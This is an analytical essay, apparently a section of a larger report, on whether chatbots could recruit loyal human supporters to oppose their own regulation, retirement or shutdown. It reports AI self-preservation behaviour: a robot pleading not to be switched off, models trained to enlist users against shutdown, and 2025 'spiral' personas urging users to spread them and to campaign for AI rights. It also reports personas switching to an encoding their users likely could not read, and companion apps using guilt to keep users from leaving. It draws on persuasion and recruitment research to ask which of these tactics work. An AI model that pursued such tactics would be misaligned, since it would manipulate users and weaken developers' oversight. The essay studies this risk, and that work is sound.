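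A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation style in the first study, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither differed significantly from zero. With so few versions to compare, the studies could have missed a moderate link, but individual strategies also ranked differently on the two effects. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinion and the worst way to get them to sign, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping them plan the act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the AI choose among all the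 techniques raised it by 23.7.

Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. This analysis was exploratory, but the result fits the distinction campaigners have long made between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters.

It also changes what the second premise requires. An AI gathering defenders could start with users who already wanted it to stay and get them to act, without having to convert anyone who wanted it shut down. On this evidence, conversation has most of its effect on action among people who already agree.

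The charity experiment in the debaters study supports the same conclusion. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and, after a text conversation, let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7 pence. The AI increased it by about 21 pence, more than three times as much. The canvassers had to type, so they lost any advantage their voice or face would have given them.

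All these actions took little effort, and the researchers had provided the money that participants donated. The first petition study also included a more tedious task, in which participants could click on the screen up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation. People who had talked to the persuasive AI made 2.3 more clicks on average, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when a petition about child poverty was excluded. This was a single task in a paid survey, but it suggests that an AI's influence on action may weaken quickly as the effort required rises.

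### When the AI's own future is at stake

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a chatbot can persuade people about its own regulation, rights or shutdown. In one study that comes close, Ye and colleagues used training data that can make a model resist shutdown, and they count a reply as resistance if the model enlists the user to advocate against the shutdown. They score what the model writes, without involving users who might act on it.

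In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 Americans divided budgets among AI safety priorities. After discussing a budget with four AI agents, participants changed their own allocations by 15.4 percentage points on average. However, the agents spoke for imaginary humans and had no stake of their own in the outcome. The study also had no control group that answered twice without discussion, so some of the change may be ordinary inconsistency.

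The closest match is an older robot study, *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018). In it, 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes planning a week and answering questions with a small humanoid robot called Nao. An experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch it off if they liked. The robot begged 43 of them not to and said it was scared. Thirteen of them left it on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no plea.

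A robot's scripted plea of a few words stopped more than a quarter of people from switching it off, even though they had only just encountered it. Some said they felt sorry for the robot or did not want to act against its will. Others kept it on because they were surprised, curious or afraid of doing something wrong, and they lost nothing by leaving it on.

The robot's friendliness made no significant difference to how many people left it on. Half the participants had met a version that joked and talked about itself, and the other half had met one that was polite and businesslike. Among those who switched the robot off despite its plea, people who had met the businesslike version hesitated longer, for about 14 seconds instead of 6. The researchers thought that an emotional outburst from a robot that had been so businesslike might have confused them. The friendly version joked with people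 for only ten minutes, so this does not show that attachment formed over a year of confiding in an AI would be irrelevant.

Some people will also give up money to spare an AI. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes an experiment by Allen and Caviola in which, in each of three rounds, participants could earn more by harming an AI. Participants did not think the AI was sentient, but many said that harming it was simply wrong or reflected badly on a person's character. They still harmed it in about 1.8 rounds on average, so the reluctance had limits even when the stakes were low.

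It is unclear whether a chatbot's obvious self-interest would help or hurt its case. Knowing that the speaker is an AI seems to make little difference. In the 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that introduced itself as an AI was as persuasive as one that claimed to be human. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a chatbot is less persuasive when people are told before the conversation that it intends to persuade them. A chatbot that asks a user to oppose its retirement reveals both its aim and its stake, which should make a stranger wary, though a devoted user might hear it as a plea from a friend.

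Researchers could test this fairly easily by having a chatbot argue against a proposed law on chatbots, and varying whether the law would affect that chatbot or only a rival chatbot. They would then compare how many people signed a petition in each case, among both new users and people who had used the chatbot for months.

### From a survey answer to loyalty

Loyalty has to last, but persuasion experiments mostly measure answers given minutes after a conversation, and much of the change in those answers fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36–42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people who had talked to an AI or a human persuader five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3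 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. When the researchers gave participants in the charity experiment a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, neither the AI's appeal nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on their donations.

A good part of a conversation's effect would last two weeks, so its fading may not matter in a dispute as short as the one over GPT-4o's retirement. The effect would not last through a legislative fight unless later conversations renewed it, and it is uncertain how well that works. The weekly surveys in the field experiment showed no sign that the effect of covert argument built up over time, but the amount of argument was tiny. Nobody seems to have tested what months of long, open conversations would do.

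People's views are harder to shift when they already feel strongly about a candidate or cause. Scientific American describes an experiment in which an AI argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump with more than 2,000 Americans and moved their preferences by only a couple of points on a 100-point scale. An AI that tried to turn a committed supporter of AI regulation into a defender of a chatbot might do no better.

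Users who are attached to a chatbot are an exception to much of this. In the field experiment, persuasive conversations were rare among people who were mostly asking about other things. But someone who talks to a companion chatbot every evening, and has read that the company will withdraw it, may bring up the subject herself and discuss it for an hour. She would supply, possibly every night, the exposure that an outside campaign has to buy. Chen and colleagues expected chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and form one-sided bonds with them.

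The field experiment offers only weak support for that expectation. The covert chatbot had a larger effect on its heaviest users, and on people who had trusted it from the start (0.060 standard deviations, against 0.021 for the others), but the difference between the more and less trusting groups could easily be chance. Participants had also used the chatbot for only a month before the covert arguments began, which is a short time to become attached. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their persuaders and participants were strangers, and that the AI's lead may not hold against persuaders whom people already know and trust. If familiarity does matter, a user's sister could be more persuasive than her chatbot, and a familiar chatbot could be more persuasive than an official she doesn't know.

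A user who is attached to a chatbot probably already wants it to stay, so a conversation with it can do little to change her opinion. If the petition experiments are a guide, the conversation has more effect on whether she writes to the company that evening. The experiments do not show whether she would write again a month later, or give up her weekends to organise other users, if her first letter achieved nothing.

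## How people join movements, and whether chatbots have recruited anyone

A user can write a letter to save her chatbot without ever speaking to another user, but the third premise requires the AI to draw her into a group. Since the 1960s, sociologists have studied how people join religious sects and protest movements, and their findings suggest what a chatbot would have to do to recruit someone. The most likely real case of such recruitment so far is a wave of "spiral personas" in 2025, chatbot characters that claimed to be awake and encouraged users to spread them.

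### Friends first, beliefs later

In *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965), Lofland and Stark followed a tiny sect on the American West Coast whose members expected God to restore the world to the conditions of Eden by 1967. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society identifies the sect as the start of the Unification Church, whose followers were later called Moonies. A missionary had brought the doctrine from Korea in 1959 and won five fully committed converts in two years. By mid-1963, Lofland and Stark counted 21 converts in all.

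They proposed seven conditions for conversion, each of which narrows the pool of possible converts. Three concern the person beforehand: she feels a lasting tension in her life, tends to look for religious solutions, and thinks of herself as a seeker. The rest concern her meeting with the group. She has to be at a turning point, such as a failed exam or a recent move. She also has to form a bond with at least one member and have no one close to her outside the group who holds her back. These six conditions produce someone who sincerely professes the faith. To become a member who gives her time and wages to it, she also has to be around committed members every day.

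People usually grew fond of members while they still found the doctrine doubtful or even "way out". Lofland and Stark wrote that "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". The missionary first won over a housewife, and the faith then spread to two of her neighbours, one neighbour's husband, and the husband's workmate. Ties to outsiders could draw people away just as strongly. A newly married student gave up the sect in tears for his wife's sake, though he still thought its message was probably true.

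The first converts professed the faith for many months but did little for it. They became more active only when the missionary moved in with two of them, a short walk from the others. A campaign for a chatbot would face the same problem, because people can agree with it without working for it.

All 15 converts for whom Lofland and Stark had full information met the seven conditions, but this was a small sample from a single sect. Breschel notes in the same encyclopedia that Lofland later said the model was not meant to be applied more widely. Snow and Phillips (1980) reassessed the model in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* and found more support for the bonds with members and the intensive contact than for the other conditions.

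### Who turns up

In *Social Networks and Social Movements*, Snow, Zurcher and Ekland-Olson (1980) combined earlier research with two sources of their own to ask why some people join a movement and similar people don't. They found that joining depended partly on personal susceptibility, but also on whether someone was socially close to the movement, had warm contact with its members, and was available, which largely means having free time and few competing commitments. A mildly curious student with a free summer may therefore join when a more sympathetic nurse with two children does not.

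The sociologist Doug McAdam (1986) tested this on a much more dangerous commitment, the 1964 Freedom Summer project, which took volunteers to Mississippi to register Black voters. Members of the Ku Klux Klan murdered three civil rights workers in its first days. McAdam used the application forms of 720 people who applied and went, and 241 who applied but withdrew. Those who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work before, and had more and stronger ties to other participants. The blog post *Activism and social linkages* quotes a passage from McAdam's work saying that the volunteers "were not appreciably more committed" than the no-shows.

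This is a stronger test than studying members alone, because the no-shows serve as a comparison group. It still does not explain why people applied, and ties to other volunteers may partly reflect a commitment that the forms did not record.

McAdam (2001), in *Beyond Structural Analysis*, later criticised his own field for relying too heavily on the finding that activists know other activists. Most studies question people after they have joined, so they can't show how many others had a friend in the movement but didn't join. People also have several ties, some of which may encourage them to join while others discourage them. And ties to members can't explain how a movement begins, because it has no members yet.

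An AI might matter most at that early stage, because it can be in contact with thousands of potential members before any of them know one another.

McAdam describes four steps in joining a movement, which he worked out with Ronnelle Paulsen. First, someone has to try to recruit the person. That person has to connect the cause with an identity she values, such as being a Christian or a good friend. The people who support her in that identity have to approve of the connection. Finally, nobody else who matters to her can object too strongly.

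*Social Networks and Conversion* (Lewis, 2014) found that friends and other social ties were not always the main point of first contact with new religions, and that the routes into a movement change as it develops. A chatbot could therefore introduce someone to a movement, even if other people have to do much of the recruiting after that.

### How few stay

By the 1970s the Unification Church had a reputation for brainwashing young people. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, the sociologist Eileen Barker (2011) describes tracking more than a thousand people who signed up for the church's residential workshops in and around London in 1979. About 90% did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. An American psychologist got similar results from 104 potential converts around the same time.

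Her book on the research, *The Making of a Moonie*, came out in 1984. According to a review in The Spectator (1984), 10% of workshop guests joined for more than a week, and 4% were full-time members two years later. Even more people dropped out before the workshops. According to Wikipedia's article on the book, fewer than one in 200 of those who had ever visited a centre were still in the movement after two years. If 40 of every 1,000 workshop guests remained, and nearly all members came through the workshops, then there were more than 8,000 visitors for every 1,000 guests (40 × 200).

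| Stage | People | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Visited a centre at least once | more than 8,000 | |
| Attended a two-day workshop | 1,000 | less than 12.5% |
| Joined for more than a week | 100 | 10% |
| Full-time members after two years | 40 | 40% |

The accounts differ on some figures. According to Wikipedia, for example, just under 25% of guests joined for more than a week, and 5% were full-time members after one year. But in every account, many people drop out at each stage and only a few become lasting members.

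Barker's *In God's Name* explains how she used such counts to test the idea of brainwashing. The church controlled almost everything about the workshop. Guests could rarely talk among themselves without a member present, and a member was likely to accompany them even to the bathroom. If this environment alone decided the outcome, all the guests should have joined. Most went home, and most of those who did join eventually left, so the pressure was not irresistible and its effects were not irreversible.

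The converts were also not especially weak or suggestible. They were disproportionately white, middle-class and idealistic, and many were looking for a religious answer to the world's problems. Barker could say this because she also surveyed people who did not join. The BRIN data catalogue lists 217 workshop attendees and 224 British members in her research.

A weekend workshop that leads 4% of its guests into years of full-time work for a church is quite effective, and the church might have gained almost none of them without it. But her results contradict the explanation that some parents had acted on when they paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children. Barker writes that many of those children returned to the movement more fanatical than before, although they would probably have left on their own.

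A popular chatbot starts with far more people than the Unification Church did. Fortune estimated that GPT-4o had about 100,000 daily users in February 2026. If slightly fewer than one in 200 became full-time campaigners, that would be nearly 500 people. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the rate comes from a very different setting. The church had fewer than 150 members in Britain when many people believed it had tens of thousands.

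### What a chatbot can and can't supply

These studies suggest that a recruiter has to reach people, win their trust, catch them when they have time, introduce them to other members, and give them something small to do first. A woman whom Barker calls Amy started small, by answering an advertisement for yoga classes. She enrolled in more classes, moved in with the group that ran them, and eventually took part in an attempted hijacking. Barker stresses that no single step turned an idealistic young woman into a terrorist.

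A chatbot can easily make contact with people and get them to do a first task. Users come to it, and in the petition experiments a short conversation with an AI led more people to sign. Trust takes longer, but some users confide in a chatbot for months before its future comes up. They would then feel affection for the chatbot before they had any belief about what it deserves, just as Lofland and Stark's converts felt affection before they believed the doctrine.

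A chatbot can't give the busy nurse a free summer, but it can suggest tasks that fit the time she has, such as a letter that takes five minutes to write at midnight. If it has a memory, it may also detect a divorce or a lost job before her friends hear about it, and so identify when she has reached a turning point.

The main thing chatbots don't provide is ties to other members. An ordinary chatbot talks to each user separately and can't introduce her to someone having a similar conversation. It can name a forum or suggest that she start one, but other people have to answer her there. A Freedom Summer volunteer who changed his mind might have had to explain himself to friends who were going. A chatbot user who skips a meeting has no friend expecting her there, and the chatbot can't detect her absence unless she mentions it.

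She would also have to recruit others for the group to grow. In *The Missing Link in the Diffusion of Protest*, Walgrave and Wouters (2014) treat recruitment as spreading from person to person, and used data on more than 7,000 participants in 48 European demonstrations to study who asks others to come. A chatbot could ask thousands of users at once, which a human organiser can't do, but it isn't a friend who would be at the protest with them.

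Because these conversations are private, the user has no human company in the cause, but her family also has no chance to object. One of Lofland and Stark's converts, a German immigrant, didn't tell his mother about his new faith until months after he had settled into it. A woman whose relatives don't know that she talks to a chatbot every night is in a similar position, even if the chatbot has done nothing to isolate her.

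### The spiral personas

Adele Lopez wanted to learn what people with so-called AI psychosis were doing with their chatbots. For *The rise of parasitic AI* (September 2025), she read hundreds and perhaps thousands of possible cases, mostly on Reddit. She concluded that psychosis was the exception, and that many more users believed they had awakened some kind of being in their chatbot and had begun to work on its behalf. The chatbots' personas constantly wrote about spirals.

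Lopez found almost no cases like this before January 2025, a few early that year, and then a sudden rise at the beginning of April, nearly always among users of GPT-4o. The update notorious for making the model flatter users came at the end of April, too late to have started the rise, so she suspects an earlier update on 27 March. Users often credited ChatGPT's new ability to remember past chats, but OpenAI released that on 10 April, which is also slightly too late unless the company had tested it widely beforehand.

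In Lopez's typical case, the user reports in April that the AI has "awakened". In May he introduces it on Reddit, with a short preamble of his own and a long statement by the persona, and begins to call the two of them a "dyad". By June they have a project, and by July the AI may be writing nearly all of his comments. Lopez says the timing varied a good deal and that she put the stages in this order partly to tell the story.

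She describes five kinds of project, which users often combined:

- "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots;
- "spores", longer files that preserve one particular persona so that it can reappear later or on another model;
- forums, chat servers and websites that spread the prompts and the beliefs around them;
- manifestos on consciousness and spirals, many of them meant to end up in the training data of future models;
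- campaigning for AI rights.

The last of these comes closest to a faction that could resist oversight. It was also the kind of project Lopez minded least. The personas' demands were fairly consistent from case to case, and the campaigning was mostly honest and usually matched something the user already valued. She regards such campaigning as the legitimate way for an unhappy group to improve its position.

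Lopez thinks that many of these users would not otherwise have started such a project. If she is right, the chatbots supplied much of what a recruiter needs, including a bond, a cause and a task. Moderators on ordinary forums tended to remove the posts, so users often set up their own forums, where they could meet others like them. They shared a vocabulary, including the title "Flamebearer" for the human in a human-chatbot pair.

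Their ties to one another may still have been weak, unlike those among the Freedom Summer volunteers. When two personas held a long conversation on a forum, the humans were often just copying text back and forth, and in one exchange the personas switched to an encoding that their users probably didn't read. Two people could relay hundreds of such messages and hardly get to know each other.

People also did some of the recruiting before any chatbot was involved. In the few transcripts Lopez found, the user had often begun by pasting in a seed prompt from someone else. She tried several of these prompts herself, and about half produced a persona of the right sort, even on GPT-5. One reader who replied to her had heard about the personas, decided to study them, and fell into what the reader called an altered mental state that lasted from April until about late June. In cases like these, a post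 or a rumour had made the person curious before the chatbot played any part.

### How good is the evidence?

Lopez was one careful observer reading what people chose to make public. Her evidence establishes that the pattern existed and looked similar across many accounts. It can't show how common the pattern was, because she had no count of the people who used the same model without encountering such a persona. She puts ChatGPT's daily users at 190 million, so 5,000 cases would have been about one in 38,000 of those users. The true number may have been much higher, because people may have kept cases private, or much lower, because not every account she looked at was a real case.

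It is easy to overestimate or underestimate the size of a visible group. Students in Helsinki once told Barker that Finland had no Moonies, though she had had coffee with five of them half an hour earlier. A month later, students in British Columbia told her that the province had hundreds, but there were only four, and she spent two days finding them. One person who posted an AI's manifestos on a dozen forums every day would similarly make its following look larger than it is.

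The risk factors are also uncertain, because Lopez had no comparison group. She judged the strongest predictors to be psychedelics or heavy cannabis use, mental illness, neurodivergence or a brain injury, and an interest in mysticism or pseudoscience. Sexual or romantic role-play with an AI did not seem to matter, which surprised her. But people who write at length on Reddit about awakened machines might be unusually interested in mysticism even if mysticism doesn't make anyone more susceptible. Barker had to survey people who attended the workshops but did not join before she could tell what distinguished those who did, and the popular picture of converts as weak-willed turned out to be wrong.

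The decline is just as hard to interpret. Lopez saw activity fall noticeably from August 2025 and thought the likely cause was the retirement of GPT-4o on 7 August. Many users grieved for the model, while others returned to their old interests. But OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying subscribers within days, and activity had still not recovered when she wrote. Perhaps most of the affected users had free accounts, or the restored version behaved differently, as many of them suspected. Some had already left by then, most often because the AI had lied to them too blatantly.

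There is little later information. In December 2025, someone rechecked the accounts from the original investigation and found about half of them still active. In 2026, a moderator of r/ControlProblem, a Reddit forum about AI risk, thought such submissions had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier number, but had not counted them. Both observations suggest a decline, though people may also have moved to private servers. There seems to be no systematic count, but OpenAI could produce one from its own records by checking how often GPT-4o claimed to be awake, and how often it then suggested that the user tell others, before and after the March update.

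### Parasites or sincere believers?

Lopez called most of these personas parasitic, because they reinforced false beliefs in their users while getting those users to spread them. Biological parasites don't need intentions, and she thought the personas' behaviour had most likely arisen by accident. The effects she saw ranged from preventing a suicide to causing one.

The researcher nostalgebraist objected in the comments that her account left out what the users believed. They may have thought they were helping conscious beings in a desperate position. If so, posting strange texts on Reddit was understandable, and "misguided altruism" would describe it better than parasitism. Similarly, a study that treated Christianity as a peculiar kind of text that infects people and makes them build churches would miss that Christians think it is true.

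Lopez replied that she had avoided writing about individual delusions partly to protect the people who had them. She agreed that most of them acted from ordinary and often admirable motives, such as curiosity and altruism. She didn't think this settled the matter, because an ant whose behaviour is controlled by a fungus might also feel happy and want to share the feeling. She also thought that altruism was only part of the motive, and that the AI had given users an inflated sense of their own importance. Another commenter suspected that the personas had strengthened a sense of importance that users already had.

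The objection is right about the users' reasons, but chatbots may still have recruited some of them. Lofland and Stark's converts were sincere too, and a missionary had recruited them. The third premise depends on where the users' beliefs came from. A user who became convinced that the AI was conscious because it kept telling her so, and then started a forum at its suggestion, was a recruit as well as a sincere believer. But if she had already campaigned for AI rights for years and used a chatbot to draft her posts, it was only a convenient tool. Telling these cases apart requires complete, dated chat histories, and Lopez had very few.

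Another commenter argued that the beliefs hardly matter, because texts containing claims of AI consciousness will spread whether or not the claims are true. Nostalgebraist answered that somebody still has to decide to pass a text on, so its spread can't be predicted without knowing what motivates people. This seems correct, and research on human movements supports it. Two people can respond differently to the same message because one has a friend in the group and the other has a worried husband.

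### What the parasite comparison predicts

Raymond Douglas's *Persona Parasitology* (2026) tried to justify the comparison to parasites by deriving predictions from it. Douglas argues that the pattern of ideas is what reproduces, in people as well as models, and that the persona is closer to a symptom. A persona could therefore be sincere and kind while the pattern behind it spread aggressively. Evidence that a chatbot means well would then be little reason to think its following is harmless.

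How a parasite spreads affects how harmful it can be. One that depends on long contact with its host needs the host to stay fairly healthy, whereas one that survives outside the body can do more damage. By analogy, Douglas expects personas in long private relationships to become relatively mild. Those that get people to post constantly could be more harmful, because the user has to function only long enough to post. The worst could be those that spread through training data, since the pattern can persist without the user once the manifesto has been uploaded. Douglas acknowledges a complication, which is that a visibly unwell user is less likely to win people over but may attract a lot of attention.

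Douglas made four main predictions:

- distinct strains would appear, each suited to a particular way of spreading;
- useful behaviours, such as seeking continuity and campaigning for AI rights, would persist while spirals and alchemical symbols gave way to other styles;
- personas would get better at evading any countermeasures, perhaps within months;
- cases would divide into very mild and very harmful ones, with fewer in between (Douglas was least sure of this).

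The second prediction is the most relevant to factions. If it is correct, support for AI rights would be among the last features to disappear as the personas moved between models, because it helps them survive on any model. A model could then also pass on a political cause that its developer never gave it.

Douglas said it would count against strong selection if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, or if personas routinely used several ways of spreading at once. Lopez's material already suggested the second, since the same pair might keep up a private relationship, share seeds and run a forum. But differentiation takes many generations, and Douglas expected it to be slow if the affected population stayed small. Late 2026 has now arrived, but activity has apparently fallen and nobody is counting it, so there are no data that could decide the matter.

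The comparison may also fail for reasons unrelated to timing. Ideas can recombine far more freely than the genes of most parasites. A language model can reason about what will appeal to someone instead of relying on chance variation, and a developer can change or withdraw the model within months. If Lopez's account of the August decline is right, a group that grew up around one model lost much of its energy when the company removed that model.

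### Bringing people together in person

The projects Lopez described took place online, but AI agents have occasionally brought small groups of people together in person. In the AI Village, a public experiment, several language-model agents work toward goals set by human operators. In June 2025 the agents organised a gathering in a San Francisco park to celebrate a story they had written. About two dozen people came, and a human volunteer hosted the event.

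The agents could handle invitations and planning, which are useful to any campaign. They also did some of what an ordinary chatbot doesn't by bringing people together in a park, where they could exchange phone numbers and carry on without the AI. But the operators had chosen the goal, and curiosity about an event organised by AI could alone explain the turnout. Spending an afternoon in a park is also a much smaller commitment than spending a summer in Mississippi.

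## What keeps people loyal to a chatbot or a group

The fourth premise requires supporters who keep helping even when it means losing money, time or reputation, and when they could use another model. Signing a single petition for a chatbot would not be enough. Supporters might keep going because of attachment to the chatbot itself or commitment to a group. Commitment can come from friendships, shared beliefs, sacrifices already made or what a member would lose by leaving. Researchers have measured attachment to chatbots in large samples since 2025, and sociologists have studied commitment in communes and sects for decades, but there is very little research on whether attachment leads to commitment.

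### How many people are attached

In a survey of 2,028 British adults, a third had turned to AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support over the previous year, and about 4% did so daily (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*).

Strong attachment is much rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to it, such as an exclusive attachment that crowds out their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so Platformer put the number at 1.2 million people.

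OpenAI warned that the estimate could change materially, because a system that looks for something rare can't catch many real cases without also raising false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 users who were not attached, for example, it would produce about 400,000 false cases, a third of the total. The system would also miss some people. And a weekly figure does not show whether the same people appear week after week, which loyalty would require.

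*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Claude models to rate 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. According to Anthropic's summary, about one in 1,200 conversations showed severe attachment, where a user might write "I don't know who I am without you". One in 2,500 showed severe dependence, where the user seems unable to get through the day without the AI. The attachment rate is about 0.08%, roughly half of OpenAI's figure, but OpenAI counted people and Anthropic counted conversations, so someone who confides in Claude ten times a week would count ten times in Anthropic's figure.

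In the conversations where users were at least moderately attached to the AI, they most often treated it as a substitute therapist, and many treated it as a romantic partner. Some kept "memory files" to preserve its identity between chats. Conversations with more attachment also more often contained signs that the user had acted on a distorted belief or on advice they later regretted. This is a correlation within single conversations, and a personal crisis could cause both the attachment and the rash decision.

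### What makes attachment stronger

To find out what causes attachment, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to chatbots that differed in warmth. They varied how much an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, behaved as if it were seeking a relationship by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in its internal activity. The coldest of the five versions was formal and distant. The warmest joked, talked about its own feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. One group of 2,028 people talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and a separate group of 1,506 talked to one only once.

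The table shows how far the relationship-seeking versions moved people's answers after repeated use, compared with the relationship-avoiding ones.

| Measure, on a 100-point scale | Difference |
|---|---|
| Sees the AI more as a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Has the impression that AI is conscious | +11.0 |
| Feels understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Feels sad when conversations end | +6.0 |
| Wants AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
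| Believes that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |
| Relies on the AI between conversations | +2.7 |

These effects are modest, and most participants still thought of the AI as a tool that isn't conscious. But the effects came from less than four hours of conversation in total, with a model far weaker than current products. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later on the desire for AI companionship or the belief that AI really is conscious.

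People's attachment to the AI also didn't track their enjoyment of it. They found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only four points more by the twentieth, while sadness at parting grew over the same weeks. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, and the warm versions produced roughly one extra case of this for every 23 users. Attachment that lasts after enjoyment fades is closer to loyalty than attachment that depends on enjoyment.

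Most of the growth in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Announcing a retirement date may therefore bring out attachment that a company's usage figures didn't show. At the end, 44% of participants took the time to say goodbye to their AI. Participants' odds of saying goodbye were about twice those of people who had used the AI only once, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the long or the short study.

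People grew most attached to a moderately warm chatbot and less attached to the warmest, which some people may have found off-putting. The typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that moderate level of warmth.

A chatbot's ability to draw on earlier conversations mostly made no difference to how attached participants became, though those who had this feature clearly noticed it. One possible reason is that people felt a warm chatbot knew them personally even when it remembered nothing about them.

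*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people, run jointly by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Its best-known finding is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, saw less of other people and depended on the chatbot more. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, and lonely people may have talked for longer, so this does not show that heavy use caused the dependence. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all makes people more dependent.

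The researchers randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. After adjusting for time spent, people who used either voice ended up slightly less dependent than those who typed, by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. This comparison is not purely experimental, because the voices led people to talk for longer, and adjusting for something that the treatment changed can distort a result.

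The two trials seem to disagree about intimate conversation. In the British trial, people who discussed their emotions relied on the AI more than people who discussed politics, by 8.6 points out of 100. In the American trial, people given personal topics became slightly less dependent than people who chose their own. But the trials used different comparison groups and measures. The British researchers asked whether people took the AI's advice or wanted to discuss problems with it. People can easily do either without needing the chatbot or feeling distressed when they can't use it, which is what the American researchers asked about.

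Participants in the two trials were not asked to give up anything for the chatbot, apart from the minute or so it took to say goodbye. The trials measured feelings that might support loyalty, but they did not measure loyalty itself.

### When a chatbot asks people to stay

A chatbot can directly pressure users to stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o play a user who chats briefly with a companion app and then says goodbye. They did this 200 times on each of six popular apps. On five of them, 37.4% of the replies used emotional pressure, such as guilt, neediness or a hint of something interesting to come. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this, so companion chatbots can work without it.

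The researchers then let 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes, had them say goodbye, and randomly varied its reply. When the chatbot replied with a polite farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds. When it said that it existed solely for them and begged them not to leave, they stayed for 42 seconds.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger led people to send a few more messages after the pushier replies. People did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of those who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to go, and many were just being polite.

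In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies and imagined that they used the app. Their average intention to stop using it was 46 out of 100 after a neutral farewell and 70 after the needy plea. The hint did not raise their intention to stop. This suggests that when a chatbot pleads with people who barely know it, they stay half a minute longer but are less likely to come back.

People who have known a chatbot for months may respond differently. For *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people with AI companions, surveyed 43, and analysed 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. Several interviewees described companions that said they feared disappearing or asked for documents to preserve their memories. These pleas often made the bond feel stronger. But anyone repelled by such pleas would probably have left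 before the researchers sought volunteers.

Guilt may be part of the difference. It had no measurable role in the 15-minute conversations, as De Freitas and colleagues had expected, since people mostly feel guilty toward someone they are already close to. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) quotes a user of the companion app Replika who worried about what would happen to "her" if the conversations ever stopped. Friends move away and couples break up, but a relationship with a companion chatbot has no natural end, so the user has to end it. Knox and colleagues propose that this could make leaving harder, but they do not test the hypothesis.

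### What held communes together

A commune had to persuade people to work for one another for years when they could walk away. The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter, in *Commitment and Social Organization* (1968), asked why some American utopian communities managed this for generations while others collapsed almost at once. Four of the mechanisms she identified are especially relevant here:

- Sacrifice means giving something up to belong, such as alcohol or sex. Having paid a high price, members want to believe that membership was worth it.
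- Investment means putting in property or labour that a person can't take back. In 1818 the Harmony Society burned the book that recorded what each family had contributed.
- Renunciation means giving up relationships that compete with the group, including friendships outside it and exclusive couples within it.
- Communion means shared meals, work and rituals that make members feel part of a whole.

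Kanter argued that sacrifice and investment keep people from leaving, while renunciation and communion make them feel close to one another. Her full list, according to Talking About Organizations' *Commitment and Community*, also includes mortification, which covers practices such as public confession that wear down a member's private self, and transcendence, the sense of belonging to something greater.

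She compared 30 communities, nine of which had lasted at least 25 years, and found that those nine had used far more of these practices. This does not prove that the practices made them last. A community that survives for decades has time to add rules, and all nine had religious origins, so faith might explain both their strictness and their survival.

The economist Laurence Iannaccone offered a different explanation in *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992) and *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* (1994). He argued that demanding groups last because their strict rules drive away people who come for the benefits and contribute nothing. Those people make the group worse for everyone, because much of what a congregation offers, such as hearty singing or help in a crisis, depends on how much the other members put in. Even a rule that seems pointless has this effect, since only people who value the group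 highly will accept it.

Suppose a campaign has 100 members. Forty give five hours a week each and 60 give nothing, so the average is two hours. Each hour of that average makes membership worth $20 a week to an active member and $5 to an idle one, so membership is worth $40 a week to active members and $10 to idle ones. The group then introduces a burdensome rule that costs every member the equivalent of $30 a week.

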